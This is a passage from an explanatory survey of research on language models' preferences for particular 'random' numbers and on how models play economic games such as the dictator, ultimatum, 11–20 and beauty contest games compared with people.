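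People could well share the models' habit of avoiding round numbers. Ansari treats it as a difference from people because Kubovy and Psotka don't mention it, but their participants chose a digit from 0 to 9, where the only multiple of 10 is 0. Kubovy and Psotka's broader idea, that people avoid obvious choices, covers round numbers, and multiples of 10 were the least popular choices in the YouTube survey. The midpoint is better evidence that models don't simply follow the human strategy.

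### Which part of the tuning matters?

Instruction tuning has several stages, and early discussion focused on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. An online essay, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, described how text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3, gave much less varied answers than its base model, including when asked for random numbers. The essay's original title blamed RLHF, but a later correction noted that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, argued that text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned on highly rated sample answers, gave less varied answers than models tuned with RLHF.

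Jang and colleagues provide better evidence on this in their July 2026 study. When they ruled out a model's favourite answer, it mostly switched to another favourite, so the preference is not limited to one particular word. Their main model was GPT-4o, whose usual answer from 1 to 100 moved from 42 to 37 when they ruled out 42. The same thing happened with shorter ranges and with letters. When they ruled out 7 for 1 to 10, it answered 3 in 71 percent of calls, and when they ruled out its favourite letter, G, it most often chose K.

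OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base version, so the researchers turned to open models to look for the cause. They gave each model five stated distributions to draw from, as they had with GPT-4o, and averaged the distance between the requested distribution and the answers. OLMo-2 was especially useful because its developers released a version from every stage of training:

| OLMo-2 version | Average distance from the requested distribution |
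|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised tuning on example answers | 0.321 |
| After tuning on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

In this model, supervised tuning raised the distance by 0.085 and preference tuning then raised it by about the same amount, so both stages contributed. Because preference tuning came after supervised tuning, the table doesn't show what effect it would have had alone. The distance for Mistral-7B, whose developers describe only supervised tuning, still rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

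More training alone does not cause the change. Qwen2.5-Coder is a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, without instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, whereas the instruction-tuned version reached 0.540.

Jang and colleagues then varied the amount of tuning directly. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that it learns in training. Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's gives the change that tuning made, and the researchers added a multiple of that change back to the base model:

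weights = base weights + α × (tuned weights − base weights)

Setting α to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 goes a quarter further than the developers' tuning. At these three settings, Qwen2.5's average distance rose from 0.198 to 0.459 to 0.519, and that of OLMo-2 after supervised tuning rose from 0.236 to 0.317 to 0.410. The prompt was the same throughout, so the question's format alone can't explain the difference between base and tuned models.

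Jang and colleagues suggest that tuning narrows the choice because it rewards one answer at a time, which makes it best to repeat whichever answer scores highest. If a model gives the number n with probability p(n) and receives a reward r(n), its average reward is Σ p(n) r(n). Suppose a reward system scores 17 at 0.81 and the other 29 numbers at 0.80, perhaps because 17 looks slightly more random. The average reward is then 0.8003 for an even spread and 0.81 for always answering 17. The formula doesn't reward variety, even though variety was the point of the request.

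This would also explain why different models favour different numbers, since a tiny difference in scores could decide which number a model prefers. It doesn't explain preferences that come from supervised tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward, though a small or one-sided set of examples might have the same effect. Jang and colleagues propose rewarding whole groups of answers for matching the requested distribution, but they haven't trained a model that way.

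### Sampling settings

Most chat services don't sample from a model's full distribution. A common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a limit such as 0.95, and drops the rest. This always removes some unlikely answers, so it could in principle have caused the narrow choices found in earlier studies.

Ansari recalculated the distributions for 1 to 30 with this limit. At a temperature of 1, truncation increased the distance from an even distribution by a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082, less than the smallest effect of instruction tuning (0.115, in SmolLM2-1.7B). Truncation can matter more at lower temperatures. In Qwen3-0.6B at 0.7, it raised the probability of the most likely number from 0.579 to 0.799 and left only five of the 30 numbers possible. On a second computer with slightly different rounding, 11 numbers remained for the same model,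 because tiny differences near the limit determine which numbers are excluded.

Raising the temperature doesn't restore the variety either. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, A's raw score was 14.75 higher than B's. At temperature τ, A is then exp(14.75/τ) times as likely as B. The requested ratio of 7 to 3 would require a temperature of 14.75 / ln(7/3), or about 17. OpenAI's limit is 2, at which A would still be about 1,600 times as likely as B.

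### Changing a preference by editing neurons

In the study of arithmetic errors, Shao and colleagues also looked for the preference inside the network. They converted its state after each layer into digit probabilities and found that the bias towards small digits mostly appeared in the last few layers. The bias came largely from a small set of neurons, units whose activity can raise or lower the probability of particular tokens. Switching these neurons off made the distribution of digits more even and corrected some of the wrong answers.

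In a November 2026 study, Huang and Liu tried something similar with free choices of a number. They searched three tuned Qwen3 models for a neuron that affects how often the model answers 17, then set that neuron's activity to zero. When the models were asked for a number from 1 to 40 in wordings not used in the search, the share of 17s rose from 2 to 77 percent in Qwen3-4B, from 0 to 69 percent in a related version of that model, and from 15 to 95 percent in Qwen3-8B. Switching off any of 100 random neurons of comparable strength raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003.

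In a second experiment, slightly boosting the same neuron in Qwen3-4B changed an answer from 17 to 15. The boost was active only before the model began to write the number. Both answers start with 1, so the text was identical up to the second digit, which differed because the boost had changed the model's stored internal state.

This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because Huang and Liu tested 18 wordings and chose the only one where an edit changed the most probable answer. On that wording, the probabilities were already close, at 0.60 for 17 and 0.40 for 15, and the edit shifted them to 0.49 and 0.51. On another wording, where 17 had a large lead, a slightly stronger edit shifted the probabilities in the same direction, but 17 remained the most probable answer.

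Changing a preference by altering a neuron doesn't show that the neuron produced the preference. Huang and Liu tested this by comparing ordinary requests for a number with requests for a uniformly random one. The two produced very different answers, with a total variation distance of 0.65 to 0.71. If the neuron were responsible for the difference, copying its activity from one request to the other should have moved the answers most of the way. It moved them 0.1 to 1.7 percent of the way on average, although some cases moved more.

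One can therefore interfere with the choice through this neuron without learning why the model made it. Huang and Liu state that the origin of the preference for 17 remains open. Their models had all gone through tuning, so the experiment can't show whether the neuron had the same effect before tuning. In two larger models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, they found no single neuron that met their criterion.

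### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models because researchers need access to a model's weights or full probabilities, and ideally to its base version too. Jang and colleagues could only sample from the large commercial models, but they asked five newer models 200 times each for a random number from 1 to 100:

| Model | Favourite | Share of answers | Different numbers given |
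|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |

Large models also choose from a narrow set of numbers and differ in their favourites. But DeepSeek V3.2 most often chose 1, which tuned models in Ansari's study almost never did, so not all models avoid the endpoints. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 for a fair generator, which suggests that a tuned model can be much less predictable than GPT-4o was.

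Instruction tuning is the best-supported explanation for how strongly models prefer their favourite numbers, and sampling settings add comparatively little. Why a particular model prefers a particular number is still unclear. How often numbers appear overall doesn't predict it, but models may learn the preference from "random" numbers in the tuning data that were chosen by people or earlier chatbots. The idea that tuning data passes on human habits may be testable, although Ansari considers it impossible to test because developers keep their tuning data private. Jang and colleagues describe OLMo-2's full training pipeline as public. The model's favourite from 1 to 30 changed from 19 to 17 with tuning, so searching its tuning data for requests for random numbers could show whether 17 was a common answer.

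## Games about dividing money

Economists study generosity, fairness and trust with simple games in which people divide money. People play these games very differently from someone who cares only about their own earnings, so researchers can use the games to test whether a language model plays more like a typical person or a purely selfish one.

### The rules and the selfish predictions

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A selfish player gives nothing.

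The ultimatum game adds a veto. One player, the proposer, offers a split of the money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither player gets anything.

Economists derive the selfish prediction by backward induction, which starts from the last decision. Suppose the players are dividing $100 in whole dollars. A selfish responder accepts any offer of at least $1, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing. A selfish proposer anticipates this, offers $1 and keeps $99. Offering $0 would be risky, because the responder would be indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

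People are much more generous. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) cites meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, showing that proposers offer slightly more than 40 percent on average and most often offer half. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reviews research showing that responders often reject offers below 20 percent. A responder who rejects $10 out of $100 gives up $10 to keep the proposer from getting $90.

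Because of these rejections, even a selfish proposer may earn the most by being generous. Suppose 95 percent of responders would accept $40 and only 30 percent would accept $10. A proposer would then earn an average of 0.95 × $60 = $57 by offering $40 and 0.30 × $90 = $27 by offering $10. Dictators can't be rejected, so comparing the two games helps separate fairness from fear of rejection. People usually offer more in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game, so fear of rejection probably explains part of their generosity.

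Rejecting money can be rational too, if the responder cares about fairness. In a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people dislike having less than others. For a responder who receives an offer of x dollars out of 100, with x below 50, accepting is worth

x − α × (100 − 2x)

The expression in brackets is how much more the proposer gets, and α measures how much the responder minds. Rejecting is worth 0 because both players then get nothing. With α = 0.5, accepting is worth less than 0 whenever x is below 25, so this responder rejects offers under $25. A selfish proposer who knows this offers $25 instead of $1. Both players are still rational and backward induction still works, so the selfish prediction is only one of several rational benchmarks for these games.

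The trust game starts with an investor who has, for example, $100 and can pass any part of it to a banker. The experimenter triples whatever the investor passes on, so if the investor passes on $50, the banker receives $150. The banker then decides how much to return. A selfish banker would return nothing, so a selfish investor would pass on nothing, although both could have gained from the tripling.

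In the public goods game, each of four players decides how much of their money to put into a shared pot, and each then receives half of the total. A player who puts in $1 gets back only $0.50, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But the four players together receive $2 for every $1 in the pot. If each player starts with $20, each ends with $40 when everyone contributes everything and with $20 when nobody contributes.

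### The first experiments on language models

In 2023, the MIT economist John Horton repeated several classic economics experiments on GPT-3, including a set of dictator games. His aim differed from that of Azaria, who claimed the same year that ChatGPT behaves more like people than like rational agents. Horton proposed using language models as simulated people, to try out ideas cheaply before running experiments on real people.

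In February 2026, Horton, Filippas and Manning revised *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), running the experiments on newer models and moving the GPT-3 results to an appendix. In their dictator games, the player chooses between two fixed divisions of money. In one game, either both players get 400, or the chooser gets 375 and the other player gets 750. In the original experiment with people, 52 percent chose the equal division, although giving up 25 would have brought the other player another 350.

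The models' choices were quite different from people's. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose whichever division had the larger total, while Llama 3 70B was more selfish. The original experiment was almost certainly in all four models' training data, so Horton and colleagues argue from this difference that the models were not just repeating published results.

The models' choices came closer to people's when the researchers told each simulated player to care only about its own payoff, only about the total payoff or only about fairness. The models followed these instructions almost perfectly. The researchers then looked for the mix of players that best matched the human choices. For GPT-4o, it was 53 percent selfish players, 37 percent concerned with the total and 10 percent concerned with fairness.

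They tested these mixtures on new two-stage games, comparing how often the models and people chose a given option. The mean squared difference fell from 0.182 without the instructions to 0.094 with the mixtures. Taking square roots, the typical error fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31, which is still large, and in some games the mixtures did worse than the plain models. The improvement also depended on human data, which the researchers used to choose the mixture.

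Giving a model a general human identity seems to help less. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma ran dictator games on several families of models and found that a human-like identity did not make them share money as people do. The results varied by model and prompt, with no clear pattern. Horton and colleagues' instructions may have worked better because they specified what the player wanted, whereas a model given only an identity has to infer it.

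### ChatGPT compared with 88,595 people

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran the largest comparison of this period in *A Turing Test*. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which they call ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4, on the four games above and two others. One was a five-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or gain at the other's expense. The other was a game about risk, in which a player opens boxes for money and loses everything if one contains a bomb.

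Each chatbot played every role 30 times, in separate sessions. The researchers couldn't pay the chatbots, so they asked each one what it would do. The human choices came from 88,595 people in more than 50 countries, mostly college and high school students, who had played the games on a teaching platform called MobLab.

To score a chatbot, the researchers repeatedly drew one of its choices and one human choice at random and checked which was more common among people. If 30 percent of people offer $50 and 5 percent offer $35, for example, a chatbot that offers $50 beats a person who offers $35. On average over the eight roles in the six games, ChatGPT-4 won 45.2 percent of these comparisons, lost 31.3 percent, and tied the rest. ChatGPT-3 won 30.0 percent and lost 45.3 percent. A randomly chosen person wins and loses equally often, so ChatGPT-4 passed this test and ChatGPT-3 failed.

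However, the score rewards popular choices, which can be selfish. ChatGPT-4 gave exactly $50 every time in the dictator game. It tied 20.6 percent of the time, so about a fifth of people also gave $50. It lost 33.9 percent of the time, so about a third of people gave a more popular amount. They must all have given the same amount, because two amounts that were each more popular than $50 would have made up over 41 percent of the choices.

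The amount was almost certainly $0, which Mei and colleagues say a significant share of people chose. If so, a program that always kept all the money would never have lost a comparison in this game. It would have looked more human than ChatGPT-4, even though it behaved exactly like the selfish agent of economic theory.

The score also doesn't measure how repetitive a chatbot is. Mei and colleagues note that a judge who knew how the chatbot usually played could reach the opposite verdict. A chatbot that always makes the most popular human choice never loses under their rule. But people's choices vary, so this judge would always consider that choice more typical of the chatbot.

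Where ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4 differed from people, they were mostly more generous. On average, both gave more as dictators, offered more as proposers, returned more as bankers and contributed more to the public good. Many people gave, returned or contributed nothing, but neither chatbot ever did. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT-4 cooperated 91.7 percent of the time, ChatGPT-3 76.7 percent and people 45.1 percent.

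ChatGPT-4's generosity usually cost it money. When researchers paired its choices with randomly selected human choices, it earned less than people did in every game they compared except the ultimatum game, while its partners always earned more.

As a responder, ChatGPT-4 was much closer to the selfish prediction. The lowest offer it would accept was most often $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would accept. Its answers also had a smaller peak at $50, near the most common human answer. It usually accepted $1 when the prompt told it to play as a mathematician, and usually demanded $50 when told to play as a legislator.

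Mei and colleagues also looked for a simple goal that would explain the choices. They assumed that each player maximises a weighted average of the two payoffs:

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

A player with b = 1 is selfish, and one with b = 0 cares only about the partner. Across all the games, the best-fitting b was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. By this measure, the chatbots were only slightly less selfish than people, but human choices varied more and the formula predicted them less well.

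The formula can't explain ChatGPT-4's equal splits, because with b = 0.5 every way of dividing $100 scores the same. A second version therefore takes the square root of each payoff, which makes very unequal divisions less attractive. The highest-scoring gift in the dictator game is now $50 with b = 0.5 and about $31 with b = 0.6.

In the ultimatum game, the simple formula fit best with b = 1, which means complete selfishness. This agrees with the earlier calculation, because people often reject low offers, so a selfish proposer can do well by offering half. ChatGPT-4's $50 offer, which looks generous in the dictator game, could equally be self-interested in the ultimatum game.

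### The chatbots' narrow range of answers

Xie, Liu and colleagues followed up in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (2024) by giving the same games to chatbots from five companies and collecting 50 answers per game from each. The answers were far more concentrated than people's. Most chatbots usually split the money equally as dictators and as proposers. In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the five cooperated every time.

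Horton and colleagues found something similar outside these games when they asked GPT-4 whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They combined four price rises with six political views that they told GPT-4 to adopt. In about half of the 24 combinations, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times.

Xie and colleagues scored the chatbots with the earlier test and also measured the Wasserstein distance between each chatbot's distribution of answers and the human distribution. This is the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

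| Chatbot | Comparisons won | Comparisons lost | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 24.1% | 22.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 41.6% | 36.0% | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 37.2% | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3% | 43.5% | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.9% | 52.9% | 22.2 |

The models rank differently on the two measures. Llama was best at imitating one typical person, but Claude was closer to people as a group, even though it lost more comparisons than it won. All five models were at least 20 from the human answers, while Llama and Mistral were only 4.5 apart.

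An older model, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, matched people most closely in the study, probably because its choices were more varied. Later versions of GPT-3.5 made less varied choices in several games, and the latest version of GPT-4 in the study made less varied choices than older ones in every game except the one about risk.

Gemini 1.5 Pro lost so often partly because of its offers in the ultimatum game. As the proposer, it frequently offered $90 to $99 of the $100, which neither a selfish player nor a typical person would do. In the dictator game, by contrast, it often split the money equally.

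### Selfish, human-like and altruistic offers

Offers this generous are common in some other models. In January 2026, Araujo and Uhlig reported an ultimatum game experiment with six models and four amounts, from $10 to $10,000. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. They also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as a responder.

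| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a 32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig distinguish three modes of play. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts almost anything as responder. In human mode, it makes fair offers and rejects low ones. In altruistic mode, it gives away well over half. The same model can switch between modes depending on the amount and the players.

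Azaria's comparison between people and rational agents has a weakness when a model makes altruistic offers. Llama 3.2 offered 67.9 percent on average, which is about 28 points above the human average of roughly 40 percent and about 67 points above the selfish offer of 1 percent. The comparison therefore classes it as "closer to people", even though people don't typically offer two thirds of the money.

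An average can also look human by coincidence. Llama 3.3's average offer of 44.1 percent is close to the human figure, but it combines very different offers. The study's statistical model estimates that Llama 3.3 offered about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20 percent when it advised a person.

For four of the six models, the share offered also fell as the stake grew, by 5 to 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Gemma's offers rose by about 6 points, and GPT-5 mini's barely changed. The decline is fairly human, since people also offer smaller shares when the stakes are high, although in standard theory the amount shouldn't affect the percentage.

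Araujo and Uhlig first suggested that training models to be helpful and polite might have made some of them too generous. But when the models explained their offers, they mostly mentioned the risk of rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI opponent to make sure it would accept. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". But written explanations are weak evidence of how a model made its choice, as the researchers warn. If the risk of rejection is the reason, the models greatly overestimate it. Llama 3.3 would itself accept an average of 10 percent, yet it offered another AI almost everything.

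Selfish offers could also lose money. Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much each proposer would lose compared with the best possible offer, assuming that people reject anything below 25 percent. GPT-5 mini, the most selfish of the six, would lose about 60 percent of its possible earnings when playing for itself against people. The exact figure depends heavily on the assumed cutoff, because lowering an offer from 25 to 24 percent means earning nothing. But the estimate still shows why the selfish prediction is poor advice for someone dealing with real people.

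Popular chatbots may be less extreme than the models Araujo and Uhlig tested. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini, and found that all five made average offers between 30 and 47 percent. The chatbots still gave up 25 to 63 percent of what they could have earned. Gu argues that repeated training on human feedback has moved the models towards human norms, and even that they now behave as if they were human. The offers fit the claim about training, but the experiment didn't vary the training. Model size could also explain the difference, because most of Araujo and Uhlig's models were small open ones that ran on a laptop.

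### Offers with and without the threat of rejection

Polachek and colleagues tested whether language models take the responder's veto into account when making an offer. The size of an offer alone doesn't show this, so between February 2025 and January 2026 they gave ten models both the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject the offer, and the dictator game, where the responder can't. They used the instructions from a 2011 experiment in north-east India, in which 916 people played the ultimatum game for 20 to 20,000 rupees. Each model answered 150 times for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth.

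This table averages the results over the four stakes that people also played for:

| Player | Given in the dictator game | Offered in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
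| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |
| People | not tested | 19% |

(The version codes in the paper's appendix suggest that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5 and "Claude Opus 4.1" was Claude Opus 4.5.)

Only the first five models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game, where refusal is impossible. The other five gave more in the dictator game, the reverse of the usual human pattern. GPT-4o's ultimatum offer of 34 percent was quite human-like by itself, but it gave 46 percent in the dictator game, so the risk of rejection can't explain its generosity.

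The people in this experiment offered only 19 percent, less than half the usual average, because the instructions encouraged low offers. The instructions explained that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. GPT-5.1 still offered 45 percent. The human benchmark depends on the wording as well as the game, so this offer is close to what people offer in most experiments but more than twice what they offered in this one.

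The instructions may also explain part of the reversed pattern. Both games' instructions recommended giving as little as possible, but the ultimatum game's included a longer argument for doing so. A model that is easily influenced by its prompt could have offered less in the ultimatum game because of that argument, not because it misunderstood the veto.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. All the prompts began by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When the researchers repeated this at the end of the ultimatum prompt, offers rose by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 for Claude Opus 4.1, but fell by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that they already had 493 rupees lowered the offers of GPT-4 and Kimi by about 15 points. Starting wealth had no significant effect on people.

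Higher stakes affected most models differently from people. People's offers fell steadily from 24 percent at 20 rupees to 12 percent at 20,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers also fell at every step, and they were never above 6 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's offers rose from 23 percent to 37, fell to 8, then rose to 14.

DeepSeek-R1 did not play like people, even though its written reasoning mentioned that people often reject offers below 20 percent and that proposers commonly offer 30 to 50 percent. In two examples that Polachek and colleagues print, it offered 5 of the 20 rupees. But its most common offer over the whole experiment was 1 rupee, and it gave almost nothing in the dictator game.

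Newer models seem better at telling the two games apart. The researchers found that three of the four models they tested from November 2025 onwards offered more in the ultimatum game than in the other game, compared with two of the six they tested earlier that year. Ten models are too few to establish a trend, and a selfish player facing real people would also offer more when the offer could be rejected.

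Only some language models play more like people than like rational agents, and only in some games. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 mostly played close to what a selfish rational agent would do, and Llama 3.2 was far from both people and rational agents. Even ChatGPT-4, which passed Mei and colleagues' test, offered equal splits as a proposer but was willing to accept $1 as a responder, which few people do.

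## Games about guessing another player's number

An offer in the ultimatum game depends on the proposer's sense of fairness and on their guess about what the responder will accept. Economists have designed other games in which fairness hardly matters and success depends on predicting the other player. Because players in these games choose numbers, a model's answer could also come from a tendency to pick certain numbers.

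### The 11–20 game

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) had 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University play a two-player game. Each player requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, without knowing the other's request, and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

Asking for 20 is safe, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 does better by asking for 19, which would earn 39. If the other player thinks the same way, 18 is better still. No single request is stable, because the best reply to any number above 11 is one less, and the best reply to 11 is 20.

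The game therefore has an equilibrium only if the players choose at random, with probabilities that leave neither of them anything to gain by changing. Let p(x) be the probability that the other player asks for x. Asking for x then earns, on average,

x + 20 × p(x + 1)

Players will only mix between numbers that earn the same. Asking for 20 always earns exactly 20, so each of the other numbers in the mix must earn 20 too:

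- 19 + 20 × p(20) = 20, so p(20) = 5%
- 18 + 20 × p(19) = 20, so p(19) = 10%
- 17 + 20 × p(18) = 20, so p(18) = 15%
- 16 + 20 × p(17) = 20, so p(17) = 20%
- 15 + 20 × p(16) = 20, so p(16) = 25%

These add up to 75 percent. To make 14 worthwhile, p(15) would have to be 30 percent, but only 25 percent is left. So 15 gets the remaining 25 percent, 14 earns only 14 + 5 = 19, and nobody asks for 14 or less. (The mix must include 20. If nobody asked for 20, then 19 could never win the bonus and would earn less than 20, so nobody would ask for 19 either, and so on down to 11.)

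The students played quite differently. Arad and Rubinstein explain the students' choices with level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps a player thinks ahead. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and asks for 20. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent and asks for 19, a level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent and asks for 18, and so on.

| Request | Level | Equilibrium | Students | Average earnings against the students |
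|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

About three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. When Arad and Rubinstein later asked them why, most of these students described this kind of step-by-step reasoning, including 77 percent of those who chose 17. Students who chose lower numbers mostly said they had guessed. A request for 12 counts as level 8, but it is much more likely to be a guess than the result of eight steps of reasoning.

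The last column follows from the students' choices and the formula above. Asking for 17 earns the most against these students, so a rational player who predicted their choices correctly would ask for 17 every time instead of mixing. The equilibrium is the right benchmark for rational play only against an opponent who also plays it.

### Trying to make models answer like the students

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on the game in early 2024: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two Claude 3 models and four Llama models. They ran each model in 1,000 separate sessions. Most models' requests were usually 19 or 20, and GPT-4's were always 19. GPT-3.5's requests varied even more than the students' and averaged about 15.5.

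To compare a model's distribution P with the students' distribution H, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each is from their average, M:

JS = ½ Σ P(x) ln[P(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σ H(x) ln[H(x) / M(x)]

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. The researchers then pooled each model's answers with the students', relabelled them at random 10,000 times and counted how often the divergence was at least as large as the real one. For all eight models, this happened in fewer than 1 in 1,000 relabellings.

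They went on to try many ways of making the answers more human. The table shows some of the results:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Game instructions only | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| An appeal to emotion | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to play as a human | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Instructions in Chinese | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Access to Arad and Rubinstein's article | 0.13 | 0.20 |
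| Fine-tuning on human choices | 0.01 (GPT-4o) | 0.03 |

Adding the demographic details of 143 American participants to the prompts did not make the answers more varied or more human. Worked examples strongly affected the answers, but mainly because the models followed them. Given examples with the answers 11, 12 and 13, GPT-3.5 answered 14 every time.

Only fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) produced answers statistically indistinguishable from the students'. It succeeded with GPT-4o (p = 0.34) but not quite with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.01). The 108 training examples had the same distribution of choices as the students, so the test compared GPT-4o's answers with the distribution it had just been trained on. Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had trained on many psychological experiments, scored 0.20.

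One likely reason for the failures is that the students thought different numbers of steps ahead, and a prompt to reason carefully or play as a human doesn't specify that variation. Some models also seem to have got the rules wrong. Claude 3 Opus sometimes explained its choice as if the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more.

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) addressed the lack of variety in the model's choices. Without special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 percent of 1,000 runs. The researchers used the method from Horton and colleagues' dictator games to fit a mix of ten kinds of simulated player to the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's students. The kinds were mostly defined by how many steps ahead they think, and the largest share, 47 percent, was a player who varies between one and three steps. The mix's choices were much closer to the students'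 than plain GPT-4o's were.

A good fit to the data used to choose the mix proves little. Manning and Horton show this with a deliberately silly set of ten players, each told to always pick one particular number. A mix of these players matched the students' answers perfectly. But when the rules changed, the players gave the same answers as before and predicted people's choices worse than plain GPT-4o did.

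The level-based mix predicted people's choices in new games better than plain GPT-4o did. Manning and Horton recruited 955 people to play four new versions of the game, with ranges of 1–10 and 1–7, and the mix cut GPT-4o's prediction error by 53 to 73 percent. They then generated 883,320 variants of the game and had people play a random sample of 1,500. In the average game, the mix gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did. GPT-4o can therefore simulate a varied group of players fairly well, but only if researchers specify the variety.

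Reasoning models don't necessarily play this game more like people. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024, updated 2025) compared three standard models with three reasoning models. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned roughly as many steps ahead as the students. OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 often chose 20 or numbers the researchers classed as random. However, this class includes 15, which an equilibrium player would choose a quarter of the time.

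### The beauty contest

In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fraction of the average, usually two thirds, wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces other readers will find prettiest.

The average can't be above 100, so two thirds of it can't be above 66.7. If all the players realise this, none of them will guess more than 66.7, so the target can't be above 44.4. Repeating the argument lowers the limit towards 0, which is the only equilibrium.

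In the level-k account, a level-0 player guesses at random, with an average of 50. With a fraction p, a level-k player guesses

50 × pᵏ

When the target is two thirds of the average guess, a player guesses 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3. Kader and Lee summarise the human experiments as showing that people mostly play at levels 0, 1 and 2, and that few choose the equilibrium of 0. Someone who guesses 0 will therefore usually lose. If the average is 30, the target is 20, and a guess of 22 beats a guess of 0.

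Kader and Lee asked each model for 100 guesses in several versions. They estimated the average number of steps using a variant of the level-k model, in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels:

| Player | Two thirds, 11 players | Two thirds, 2 players | Four thirds, 11 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 7.09 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.33 | 0.00 |
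| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.86 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| People in earlier experiments | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

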